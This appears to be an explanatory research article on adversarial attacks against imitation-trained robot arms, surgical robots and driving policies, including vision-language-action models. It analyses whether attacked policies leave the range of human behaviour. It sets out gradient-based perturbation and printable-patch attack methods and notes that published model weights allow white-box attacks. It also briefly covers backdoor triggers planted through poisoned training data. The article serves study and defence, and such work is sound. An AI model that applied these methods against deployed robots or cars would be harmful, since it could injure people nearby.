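# Adversarial changes to what imitation-trained robots and cars perceive

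## What does it mean to attack what an imitation-trained policy sees?

Behavior cloning trains robots and self-driving cars by example. A person performs a task, such as driving a car or steering a robot arm by remote control, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A neural network then learns to output the person's action when given the matching observation. The observation consists of camera images and often also joint positions, speed or a command. Engineers call the trained network a policy, which is a function from observations to actions.

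An attack on what the policy sees changes the network's input without changing the network. Someone tampers with the camera feed or leaves a printed picture on the table, and the policy outputs an action that no demonstrator would have taken in that scene. These attacks matter because some people propose imitation as a safer design for capable machines, reasoning that a system trained only to copy people should do only what a person would do. Inputs designed to make the policy act unlike a person test that idea fairly directly.

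### Copying a demonstrator

In its simplest form, as Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) put it in *Diffusion Policy*, learning from demonstrations is ordinary regression from observations to actions. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, give the standard training objective, a mean squared error:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\,\|\pi_\theta(o)-a\|^2$$

Here D is the set of recorded pairs, o is an observation, a is the action the demonstrator took, and π is the policy, with weights θ. Training adjusts θ until the average distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's is small. The formula has no term for dropping the cup or leaving the road. The average covers only recorded observations, so it does not directly constrain the policy's output for images missing from the recordings, including altered ones.

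The method goes back to ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 simulated road images, each with a computed steering direction, and *ALVINN* (1988) mentions learning from a human driver only as a plan. By 1990 he had carried out that plan with a network described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. It took a 30-by-32 image as input and the driver's current steering direction as its target, learned in about five minutes, and then drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

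Later driving networks used the same method but were larger. In *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022) distinguish modular systems, which split perception, planning and control among separate components, from end-to-end systems, in which one network or a group of them turns sensor input into driving decisions. They list conditional imitation learning, which adds a command such as "turn left" to the input, among the well-known imitation methods.

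The diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues, used on robot arms, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the image, until a short sequence of actions remains. The largest imitation-trained policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by further training pretrained image-and-text models on robot demonstrations. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) names RT-2, OpenVLA and the π models as representative. OpenVLA divides the range of each action number into 256 bins and predicts a bin the way a language model predicts the next word. Its training loss is therefore a classifier's cross-entropy rather than squared error, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains. An attacker can usually work with whichever loss trained the policy, so the difference matters less for attacks than one might expect.

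### One turn of the control loop

In one of the tasks that Chi and colleagues ran on real hardware, a UR5 industrial arm pushes a T-shaped block across a table into a marked outline. An image encoder, the first part of the network, compresses a camera frame into a list of numbers, and the rest of the policy turns those numbers into a sequence of future actions. This takes about 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card. In tasks that need a gripper, each action typically consists of seven numbers, which *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) lists as three for position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper.

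The arm carries out only the first few actions of the sequence. Chi and colleagues found that eight steps worked best on most of their test tasks, because fewer made the motion inconsistent and more made the robot slow to react. On the UR5, the policy issues ten commands per second, and the controller fills in the gaps so that the motors receive 125. When the arm finishes these actions, it and the block have moved, and the cycle begins again with a new frame from the cameras.

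Engineers call this arrangement closed loop, because each action changes the next observation. This can help or hinder an attacker. If one altered frame sends the arm two centimeters too far left, the next clean frame shows the error, and the policy may steer back. Or the error may carry the arm into a position that no demonstration covers, where the next action is worse. Pomerleau faced this second problem even without an attacker. People drive down the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of getting back to it. To address this, he shifted and rotated every camera image to make 14 extra ones, as if the van had drifted, and corrected the steering direction for each.

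A large error in the action for one frame is weak evidence that the task will fail, so researchers have to test the attack by running the policy in a closed loop.

### The attacker's problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin by fixing the set of changes that the attacker may make, and then treat the attack as a search for the worst change in that set. For a policy this reads

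$$\max_{\delta\in S}\; L(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\,a)$$

where δ is the perturbation, S is the allowed set and L is now the error on a single observation. Training changes the weights to make the error small; the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to make the same error large. The usual choice of S allows every pixel to change by at most ε, the perturbation budget, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, give 8/255 as an example of a small budget, which is about 3 percent of the brightness range.

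The attacker also needs a reference action a, and there may be no demonstrator available to provide it. Chen and colleagues take it either from the training recordings or from the policy's own output on the unaltered frame.

The search itself relies on the gradient. The same calculation that tells a training program how to adjust each weight can tell an attacker, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the error. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses this information once: it moves every pixel by the full ε in its harmful direction. The method is crude, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its designers built it for speed and not to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size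 α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_o L(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),a)\big)$$

The clipping is the "projection". Whenever a step pushes a pixel beyond the budget, the algorithm moves it back to the limit. It also keeps the altered pixel between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. A single step from δ = 0 with α = ε gives the fast gradient sign method. But if the reference action is the policy's own output and the policy is deterministic, the squared error and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the search has to start from a random point inside the budget.

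Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around a single test image and found that the final errors clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will produce much larger errors. However, their networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs, each independently of the others. The formula doesn't account for later frames, so in a closed loop the perturbation that maximizes the error on the current frame may not be the one that does the most harm by the end of the task.

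### Choices open to the attacker

A perturbation can cover the whole image or a small part of it. To change every pixel, the attacker has to get between the camera and the network by breaking into the robot's software or its data link. An adversarial patch is a picture that the attacker prints and puts in the scene, where the camera captures it. The patch can be conspicuous because its pixels can take any value, but its area and possible locations limit the attacker.

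The attacker can compute a new perturbation for each frame, which fits the scene closely but requires gradient calculations at the speed of the control loop, or compute one universal perturbation in advance and add it to every frame. Kalra and colleagues compute a universal perturbation by adding up the gradients over all the images in the demonstration data, taking one signed step, clipping to the budget, and repeating. Running the attack then requires no further gradient calculations.

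The attacks so far have been untargeted, meaning that the attacker wants any error. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an action and searches for the perturbation that brings the policy's output closest to it. In the formula, the chosen action replaces a, and the step goes down the gradient instead of up. Chen and colleagues give "always move to left" as an example. An attacker could also try to steer a VLA through a long sequence of chosen actions, but *AttackVLA* (2025) described such attacks as largely unexplored.

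Then there is the question of what the attacker knows. Kalra and colleagues use three levels:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the policy's weights and can compute gradients through it.
- In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows the type of algorithm and the network design, trains a stand-in policy of the same kind, and attacks that.
- In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, builds the perturbation on some other policy, and hopes that it also works on the victim.

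Gray- and black-box attacks depend on transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one policy also works against another. Real attacks can fall between the levels. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) describes a patch attack on VLAs that needs only the image encoder's weights. These are easy to get for OpenVLA, whose encoder combines SigLIP and DINOv2, two vision networks that anyone can download. *OpenVLA* (2024) also came with a public release of the full model and its code. If a company runs a published policy without retraining it, every attacker has white-box access. Retraining on the company's own robot would change the weights and make the attacker rely more on transfer.

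### Why a patch needs random views

A perturbation optimized for one exact image often stops fooling a network when the angle, lighting or camera noise changes, as Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) observed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. These conditions change constantly when a patch is in front of a moving machine. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) gives the example of a patch on a traffic sign, which grows in the image as the car approaches. A robot's wrist camera moves with the arm, and the attacker cannot count on placing the patch precisely.

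The remedy that Athalye and colleagues proposed is to put the variation inside the optimization. They called it expectation over transformation. At each step the algorithm draws a few random transformations, applies them, and follows the average gradient, so that what survives is a pattern that works across the whole range. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, applied this to a printable sticker. Written for a policy, the problem becomes

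$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a),\,t}\big[L(\pi_\theta(A(p,o,t)),\,a)\big]$$

where p is the patch, t is a random shift, rotation and scaling, and A pastes the transformed patch into the image o. Because the average also runs over many images, the patch does not depend on what else is in view.

This works on real objects, at least against image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized surface pattern, and a standard classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labeled as one in 59 of 100. When Brown and colleagues put their sticker next to a banana, the network's label changed from "banana" with 97 percent confidence to "toaster" with 99 percent. The sticker also had some effect on a phone app whose network they had not used, but only when it filled a significant fraction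 of the image.

Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack robust to a wider range of transformations requires a larger change to the input. The attack is also made robust only to the kinds of variation the attacker includes. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues simulated lighting, camera noise and the printer's color errors. Chen and colleagues, who optimized patches against diffusion policies, used random shifts, rotations, scalings and shears of a flat picture, which leaves out shadows and an arm passing over the patch.

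### Poisoned data and ordinary surprises

Some attacks begin before deployment. In data poisoning, the attacker adds altered examples to the training set, and the policy learns the fault along with the task. A common version is the backdoor, in which the policy behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as an object on the table, comes into view. A trigger could look the same as an adversarial patch, but it works only if the attacker has tampered with training, whereas a patch exploits a policy trained on clean data. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists backdoor attacks and adversarial attacks as separate kinds.

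Policies also fail without an attacker when the world differs from the recordings they were trained on, which engineers call distribution shift. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, and it drove well in that direction. On the way back, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. He found that the network had learned only weak detectors for the road itself and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. An attack differs from distribution shift in that the attacker searches the allowed inputs for one that makes the policy fail.

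The literature does not always make this distinction. The account of visual adversarial attacks in *When Alignment Fails* includes experiments in which noise and brightness changes made VLAs less accurate. If nobody chose the noise or brightness to cause the error, these results, like the ditch, are not examples of attacks, however far the success rate falls.

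## When does an attacked policy do something no human demonstrator would?

People do not all act alike, so there is rarely one correct action to compare a policy with. A distribution is a fairer standard. Write p(a|o) for the probability that a demonstrator takes action a given observation o. The human range for that observation contains the actions that are not too improbable:

$$H_\tau(o)=\{a : p(a\mid o)\ge \tau\}$$

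For a continuous action such as a steering angle, p is a probability density. The threshold τ is a matter of judgment, because a value of zero would include even a swerve caused by a sneeze in human range, while a high value would exclude sensible but unusual driving. We don't know p exactly, since the training recordings are only a sample from it, usually with one action for each observation.

Suppose drivers at one right-hand bend steer between 8 and 14 degrees to the right, while steering angles across the whole dataset, which includes junctions and U-turns, range from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. An attacker alters the camera image, and the policy steers 12 degrees to the left at this bend. That angle is normal for the dataset as a whole, which probably contains many examples of it, but it differs by at least 20 degrees from what any driver did at this bend.

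A policy can leave human range in three ways:

- An *unseen action* lies outside everything the demonstrators did anywhere, such as steering 45 degrees left.
- A *misplaced action* is one that the demonstrators did take, but never in such a scene. Steering 12 degrees left at the right-hand bend belongs here.
- An *unlikely sequence* consists of actions that are each ordinary for their scene but that no person would string together.

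Unlikely sequences of actions are the easiest to miss. When a box sits in the middle of a wide road, half the drivers might pass it on the left and half on the right. While the box is still some way off, both choices are common at every frame, but a driver who has picked a side sticks with it. If an attacker nudges the policy left, then right, then left again, the car hits the box even though each action is within the human range. The probability of each action, p(a_t|o_t), can be large at every step t while the probability of the whole sequence, p(a_1, …, a_T | o_1, …, o_T), is close to zero.

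The demonstrator is also not always human. *CARLA* (2017), which introduced a driving simulator of that name, describes an imitation-trained policy that got 80 percent of its demonstrations from an automated agent and only 20 percent from a human driver. Both *CARLA* and *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) injected noise into the expert's steering during recording, so that the expert had to bring the car back on course. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, the noise was meant to teach recovery. Such datasets therefore contain sharp corrections on straight roads. Each correction is paired with an image from a car that has drifted, so the same correction from the middle of the lane would be misplaced.

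### What the output format rules out

Many policies cannot output an action in which any single number falls outside the range seen in the demonstrations. The diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues rescales each number so that the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations become −1 and 1, and it clips its prediction to that interval at every denoising step. Trained on the driving data above, it could never steer more than 30 degrees. OpenVLA is slightly stricter. Its 256 bins divide the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each number in the training data, so it cannot output the most extreme 2 percent of the demonstrated values.

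A learned codebook restricts the output in another way. The Vector-Quantized Behavior Transformer (VQ-BeT), one of five policy types that Kalra and colleagues attacked, compresses short stretches of demonstrated action into a limited list of codes. For each new observation, it picks from that list and adds a learned correction to the action that the code stands for. The correction has no strict limit, so the codebook makes unseen actions unlikely but still possible. A plain regression network's output has no limit unless its designers add one.

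Limiting each number in an action separately still allows combinations that no demonstrator used. If the demonstrators steered sharply only at low speed, a policy with one limit for steering and another for speed could still combine the sharpest turn with the highest speed. Some attacks on robot arms aim for an action with every number at its maximum, which the limits permit but the demonstrations may never have come near.

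None of these formats prevents a misplaced action. The designers fix the possible outputs before any image arrives, but the range of actions humans take depends on the image. At the bend, the format permits a 60-degree range of steering angles, and the drivers used 6 degrees of it. The network chooses an angle within the 60 degrees based on the camera image, which the attacker has changed.

*Off the Rails* (2026) shows this with a planner that scores a fixed set of candidate trajectories and picks the best. The attack, called DERAIL, adds hard-to-see perturbations to the camera images. In example scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, it made the planner DiffusionDrive switch from safe paths in the middle of its lane to unsafe candidates in the same set. Because the set already contained dangerous trajectories, the attacker only had to change which candidate scored highest.

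Formats that output several actions at once protect slightly better against unlikely sequences. If a code stands for a stretch of motion that a person performed, the motion within that stretch is roughly human. But the policy soon chooses again (after about a second, on the UR5 arm described earlier), and the format doesn't ensure that the next stretch fits the last one.

### The claim that imitators stay within human range

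The case for imitation as a safer design has a formal version. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove it for an unusual kind of imitator. Theirs starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it keeps the most probable candidates, with a parameter α setting how many, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it:

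$$\pi^{i}(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^{\alpha}_{h}}\pi'(a\mid h)$$

Here h is the history of actions and observations so far, and Π with its indices is the set of candidates the imitator keeps. When the candidates disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator.

If the true demonstrator is among the candidates kept, the minimum cannot be higher than that demonstrator's probability. So the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, and never takes one the demonstrator would certainly avoid. This may be the best formal version of staying within human range for single actions. The paper's main safety theorem extends the idea to whole sequences of events: if an event would have been sufficiently improbable with the demonstrator in control throughout,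 it is also improbable with the imitator in control. In a toy example with about half a million candidate models, the imitator helped choose restaurants for fussy clients over 32,768 steps. It asked the demonstrator about 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs.

The proof needs several things that a behavior-cloned robot lacks:

- The true demonstrator has to be on the list of candidates. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in many real contexts.
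- α has to be smaller than the prior probability of the true demonstrator, preferably by a few orders of magnitude. They have no general advice on how to estimate that probability.
- The demonstrator has to remain available for questions, though the questions become rarer.
- The setting has to be "fair", which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts differently depending on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action.

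Even where all this holds, the theorem about events gives a weak bound. With 16 possible actions, 1,000 steps, a prior probability of 0.1 for the true demonstrator and α = 0.001, the bound drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about e to the power of −1.6 million. Cohen and colleagues call the steep dependence on the prior a weakness. The inequality for single actions seems more useful.

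Of the theory's conditions, fairness is the one an attack is most likely to break. The theory allows almost any environment, including one with an attacker, as long as the imitator and the demonstrator face the same attacker. The comparison between them fails if someone alters the camera feed only while the imitator is in control, or if the demonstrator sees the real road while the imitator receives a doctored image.

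An ordinary behavior-cloned policy has a single model and never asks for help, and the guarantees for it concern average error. Cohen and colleagues describe one such guarantee from Ross and Bagnell (2010). If a policy errs on a fraction ε of the situations that arise when the demonstrator is acting, its error over an episode of T steps under its own control is at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because mistakes can build up in a closed loop. Neither ε nor the training loss measures error on an attacker's images.

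### What would a person do with the altered image?

An ideal imitator would reproduce p(a|o), the distribution of human actions a given an image o, for every possible image, including altered ones. Given an altered image o′, it would act as a person shown o′ would, so an attack could change its actions only as much as the same image would change a person's. An attacked policy can therefore be judged against both p(a|o), what people do in the real scene, and p(a|o′), what people do when they see the altered image.

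If people cannot see the change, the two standards are the same. An attack that makes the policy violate them is evidence that the trained network is not an ideal imitator, so it doesn't count against the claim about ideal imitators.

People may also see a change and ignore it. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) describes its painted road lines as easy for human drivers to distinguish and ignore. That is plausible, but other attacks may affect people's judgments. In *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) showed 100 car owners pictures of a stop sign and a road, with and without an attack. The road attack was a dirt-like patch that defeats lane detection. The owners rated the attacked pictures lower, both for how clearly they showed the sign or lane lines and for how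 safely a human driver would cope.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) asked drivers whether they would take over from automated steering at various moments before an adversarial road patch succeeded. For two versions of the patch, fewer than 15 percent chose to, about the same as for a plain, harmless patch. Drivers seem to notice that the road looks worse and mostly let the automated steering continue.

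A visible change can also make people more careful. A driver may slow down for strange marks, and someone operating a robot arm may stop to move an unfamiliar picture off the table. p(a|o′) then includes braking and stopping, and a policy that carries on as if nothing had changed could be doing something no human demonstrator would.

### Images that mislead people too

The two standards differ most when the altered image changes what people think they see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations made for networks can do this. Because they could not compute gradients through a brain, they optimized each perturbation against ten image classifiers at once, after adding a layer to each that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the center of gaze. Thirty-eight people then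 sorted pictures into one of two classes, such as cat or dog. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a series of high-contrast noise patterns. The perturbation budget was 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the small budget that Chen and colleagues gave as an example, and the perturbation was visible on the screen.

Any noise makes a picture harder to recognize, so the experimenters needed a control. They added the same perturbation upside down, which changed fewer than 1.5 percent of two test networks' answers. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the upside-down control. In another condition, neither available answer was right. For example, people might have to label an airplane perturbed toward "dog" as either a cat or a dog. They chose the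 attacker's class more often than chance. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that accuracy in this experiment fell by about 10 percent. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original class.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives a more precise figure from its first experiment. The attacked pictures raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control (95 percent confidence interval). The two papers probably report the same data, because they share several authors and have identical numbers of participants in every group.

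They then ran new experiments with no time limit. People saw two versions of one picture side by side and chose, for example, the one that looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed an omelet. Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants and used perturbation budgets from 2 to 16. On average, people chose the version perturbed toward the named category 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, at a budget of 2, people chose that version on 52 percent of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3 percent.

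These effects are real but small, and the task magnifies them because the two versions showed the same object, so a slight push could decide the answer. When people classified single pictures, Veerabadran and colleagues found relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives more reason for doubt, though it examined other kinds of adversarial image. It found that agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance after controlling for details such as the choice of images and answer options. A driver whose perception shifted by a couple of points would almost certainly still steer 8 to 14 degrees right at the bend.

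Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much larger effects by making the perturbations with a network that had been trained on attacked images to resist them. They limited each perturbation to a Euclidean length of 30 across the 150,528 numbers in an image, or about 8 percent of the brightness range per number if spread evenly. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. About 90 percent of their answers no longer matched the original picture. When the perturbation aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, against 11 percent by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, and perturbations from a standard network barely affected people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) also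 found that common attacks produce images that fool people, so the label used to score a network no longer matches the one a person would give.

Whether an attacked policy does something no human demonstrator would do can therefore depend on which network the attacker used to create the perturbation. If it was an ordinary network, people see the same bend as before, and no demonstrator would steer left whether shown the original image or the altered one. If the network was trained to resist attacks, the perturbation may make the road look to people as if it bends left. A person shown that image might steer left too, although that is still the wrong action for the road.

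In all of these experiments, people named or compared objects in still pictures, so the results don't show how much an altered image would change a person's steering.

### What task success leaves out

Experiments on attacked policies often report the policy's success rate at its task. People fail at tasks too, so a lower rate doesn't prove that the policy did anything a person wouldn't.

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three types of policy on a real surgical robot working on artificial tissue. Even with clean images, the policies succeeded in only five to seven of ten suturing trials, and small errors of direction could snap the needle. One attack imitated a change in lighting to turn a wrist joint in a chosen direction. During suturing, it changed that joint's action by an average of only 0.2 to 0.7 percent, depending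 on the policy, and all the trials failed. Other joints may have moved more. But if all the actions changed this little, the experienced operator who gave the demonstrations could have made any one of them, and the failures would be evidence, at most, that the operator was unlikely to make them in that sequence.

Descriptions of the motion are more informative here than success rates, which don't distinguish between kinds of failure. When Jin and colleagues tried only to disrupt the task, two of the policies tended to overshoot early, and the gripper moved abruptly far beyond the intended direction. It is hard to imagine a trained operator doing that. The diffusion policy moved more smoothly, but small errors accumulated until it missed its grasp or held the needle badly.

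A policy's output can also leave the range of human behavior without causing a driving failure. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), patches in the CARLA simulator made driving networks aim left on a straight road, but the cars received no command to turn left. In two of the agents, NEAT and TCP, built-in rules stood between the network's prediction and the steering. When the researchers replaced the prediction with a constant left turn, the car still stayed in its lane. The patches caused a lane infraction only when the researchers switched off TCP's rules. The network's output was a misplaced action while the car's behavior was normal, so an experiment's result depends on which of the two it measures.

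The size of the error in a policy's action is a more direct indication of whether the policy has left the range of human behavior. On simulated driving videos, *UniAda* (2026) reports an average steering error of about 29.2 degrees against CILRS, an imitation-trained driving network, compared with about 1 degree for the fast gradient sign method. If drivers at a bend differ by 6 degrees, a 1-degree change will usually stay within the human range, while a 29-degree change will always leave it. Researchers could make this comparison routinely if they recorded several drivers in the same scenes to measure that range.

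No published study appears to have tested this directly by showing people the attacked images and recording how they steer or use the controls. The nearest equivalent for a game is *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), in which amateur Go players checked that an altered board was equivalent to the original. In one test, they then confirmed that every move the attacked network recommended turned a win into a loss. However, these agents did not learn by imitation, and the players judged moves instead of choosing their own.

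Studies of driving and surgery have mostly measured whether people notice something wrong. In an informal experiment by Jin and colleagues, nine students watched recordings of the attacked surgical robot and took 1.8 to 6.3 seconds on average to react, depending on the attack. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) cast bright stripes resembling lane markings by letting sunlight through a panel with two openings. People watching driving videos raised no alarm about the stripes 80 percent of the time on a clear day and 85 percent on a wet road. But 86 percent also raised no alarm on a clear day without any attack, so the stripes barely changed how often people reacted. The viewers may have dismissed the stripes as ordinary sunlight or taken them for real lane markings, and only a record of their steering could show which.

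Anyone running such a study would also have to decide what to show the human participants. The surgical policies received an image of 224 by 224 pixels, while the operator who trained them worked through the surgeon's console. Someone who sees the full scene has information that the policy lacks. A fair test would give people the same frames as the policy, at the same resolution and speed, after checking that they can do the task from clean frames in that format.

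## Why can a small change in the image change the action so much?

A 3 percent change in the brightness of one pixel has almost no effect on a policy. But an attacker can change every pixel at once and choose the direction of each change, and standard training does little to stop their effects from adding up. Once the robot acts on the result, its motion can enlarge or shrink the error.

### Thousands of tiny changes

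Several of the simulated robot arms that Chen and colleagues attacked use camera images of 84 by 84 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, so an image contains 21,168 numbers. The simplest policy would multiply each number by a weight and add the results to get one action number, on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion policies use. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001 and the perturbation budget is 0.03, the value in most of Chen and colleagues' attacks.

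Changing one input by 0.03 moves the action by 0.00003, which is far too little to matter. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the action the same way:

$$21{,}168\times 0.001\times 0.03\approx 0.64$$

That is nearly a third of the action's full range. If the attacker chose the signs by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms:

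$$\sqrt{21{,}168}\times 0.001\times 0.03\approx 0.004$$

The aligned changes have about 145 times the effect of the random ones, even though every input changes by the same amount in both cases. A policy that passes a test with random noise may therefore still be easy to attack. Chen and colleagues' policies mostly performed about as well with random noise as without it, even where an attack with the same size limit made them fail.

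The argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote the shift as εmn for n inputs with an average weight size of m. They illustrated it with logistic regression, a linear classifier for which the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst perturbation. Their classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent, which rose to 99 percent under attack. The budget was large, at 0.25, but people can still read such digits easily.

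The attack is harder on a robot whose policy outputs several action numbers at once. Suppose there are seven outputs, each with its own weights, and the signs of those weights are unrelated across outputs. No single perturbation can align with all seven sets of weights, but the attacker can change each input value in the direction that moves most of the outputs as intended. Each output then moves by about 0.20 in the direction the attacker wants, which is still about 45 times the shift from a perturbation with random signs.

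A patch changes fewer numbers in the image, but changes each one more. For some tasks, Chen and colleagues optimized patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each containing 867 numbers. If the scene behind the patch is mid-gray, each number can change by 0.5, and the action of the one-output policy moves by about 0.43.

Real policies are not linear. Many networks behave linearly only within separate regions of their input space, and their effective weights change when the input crosses from one region into another. If the linear explanation were exactly right, an image and its attacked version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this prediction on image classifiers and found that the two images lay in different regions, with significantly more non-linearity in the attack's direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies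 the assumption behind the linear explanation.

The linear example doesn't hold exactly in a real network, because the effective weights change from one region to the next. But the total shift in the output is still the sum of many small shifts, and it can be large if the weights mostly keep their signs across regions. Where the signs do change, projected gradient descent can adjust the change to the image. The linear example therefore explains how a large shift is possible, but not how large it will be in a real network. It also does little to explain attacks that work by resemblance, such as painted road lines that a driving network treats as a curb.

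### Low average error, large worst-case error

Deep networks do not have to be this sensitive. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that stays constant near each training image and still gives different images different outputs. Standard training does not require the network to learn such a function.

The linear example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the 21,168 inputs show a motionless wall, and the right action depends only on the joint angles, which the policy handles perfectly. The ideal weight on each of those inputs is then zero. But weights of ±0.001 remain from the network's random starting values, and a constant term cancels their combined effect when the wall looks as it usually does. In the recordings, camera noise moves each input independently by about 0.002, or half of one brightness step in an 8-bit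 image.

The typical error in the action is then 0.0003, so the mean squared error that training minimizes is less than one ten-millionth. At the worst point within 0.03 of the wall's usual appearance, the squared error is about 0.4, nearly five million times larger. More recordings of the same wall would not help much, because the gradient for each leftover weight is only about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so plain gradient descent would barely change the weight. Tests on new recordings would also show a tiny error.

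A real scene varies more than a blank wall, but a fixed camera above a table still records many pixels that hardly change. The weights on those pixels have little effect on the average error but can have a large effect on the worst-case error.

Training on noisy images makes the average error cover a neighborhood of each image, but it gave little protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with a digit classifier. They randomly added or subtracted the full budget at every pixel during training. The fast gradient sign method still fooled the network on 86.2 percent of images, compared with 89.4 percent for the same kind of network trained without noise. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so the average error over noisy images is a poor guide to the error on the worst one.

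Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, define a worst-case measure for a whole run of a policy:

$$\Theta(\pi)=\max_s\big[V^{\pi}(s)-\min_{\mu}V^{\pi\circ\mu}(s)\big]$$

V is the policy's expected total reward from a starting state s, with later rewards counting for less. The adversary μ may replace each observation with any other within the budget, and π∘μ is the policy acting on those replacements. Θ is the largest drop in expected reward that the adversary can cause from any starting state. To limit Θ, Wu and colleagues restrict the policy's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the policy's output can change with its input. A small average error does not by itself restrict this constant.

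### Is the image encoder the weak part?

In a diffusion policy, a small change in the image could be amplified in the image encoder or in the later stage, which turns the encoder's output (its features) into motion. Chen and colleagues suspected the encoder because earlier studies had found that attacks on image-generating diffusion models worked by disturbing the encoder.

To test this, Chen and colleagues took 1,000 training images and computed the squared distance between each image's clean features and its features after alteration, once with random noise and once with an attack, both limited to 0.03. They compared two policies with the same type of network. The attack defeated the policy that moves a can between bins but failed against the one that lifts a block. The successful attack moved the features much further than random noise did. Chen and colleagues title their discussion "What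 Is Being Attacked Is the Encoder", but in their appendix they claim only that an attack's success correlates with a disturbed encoder.

The correlation is fairly weak evidence about which part of the policy is vulnerable. In these policies, a camera image can affect the action only through the features the encoder extracts from it. Any successful attack therefore has to change those features, even if the encoder changes them only slightly and the later stage turns that small change into a large change in the action.

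Distance is also a poor measure of harm. The later stage may respond strongly to a small change in one direction and not at all to a large change in another. The two policies have separately trained encoders, whose features may differ in scale, so the same distance may disturb one policy more than the other. Lifting a block is also simpler than moving a can to the correct bin, so the arm may tolerate larger errors when lifting.

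A more direct test would bypass the encoder by adding a random change to the clean features, equal in size to the change the attack caused, and passing the result to the later stage. If the robot still failed, the size of the change would be enough to explain the failure. If it succeeded, the direction would matter too, and the later stage would be part of the cause. Attacks that use only the encoder's weights, like the one on VLAs described earlier, also help to separate the stages, because they use no gradient from the part that chooses actions.

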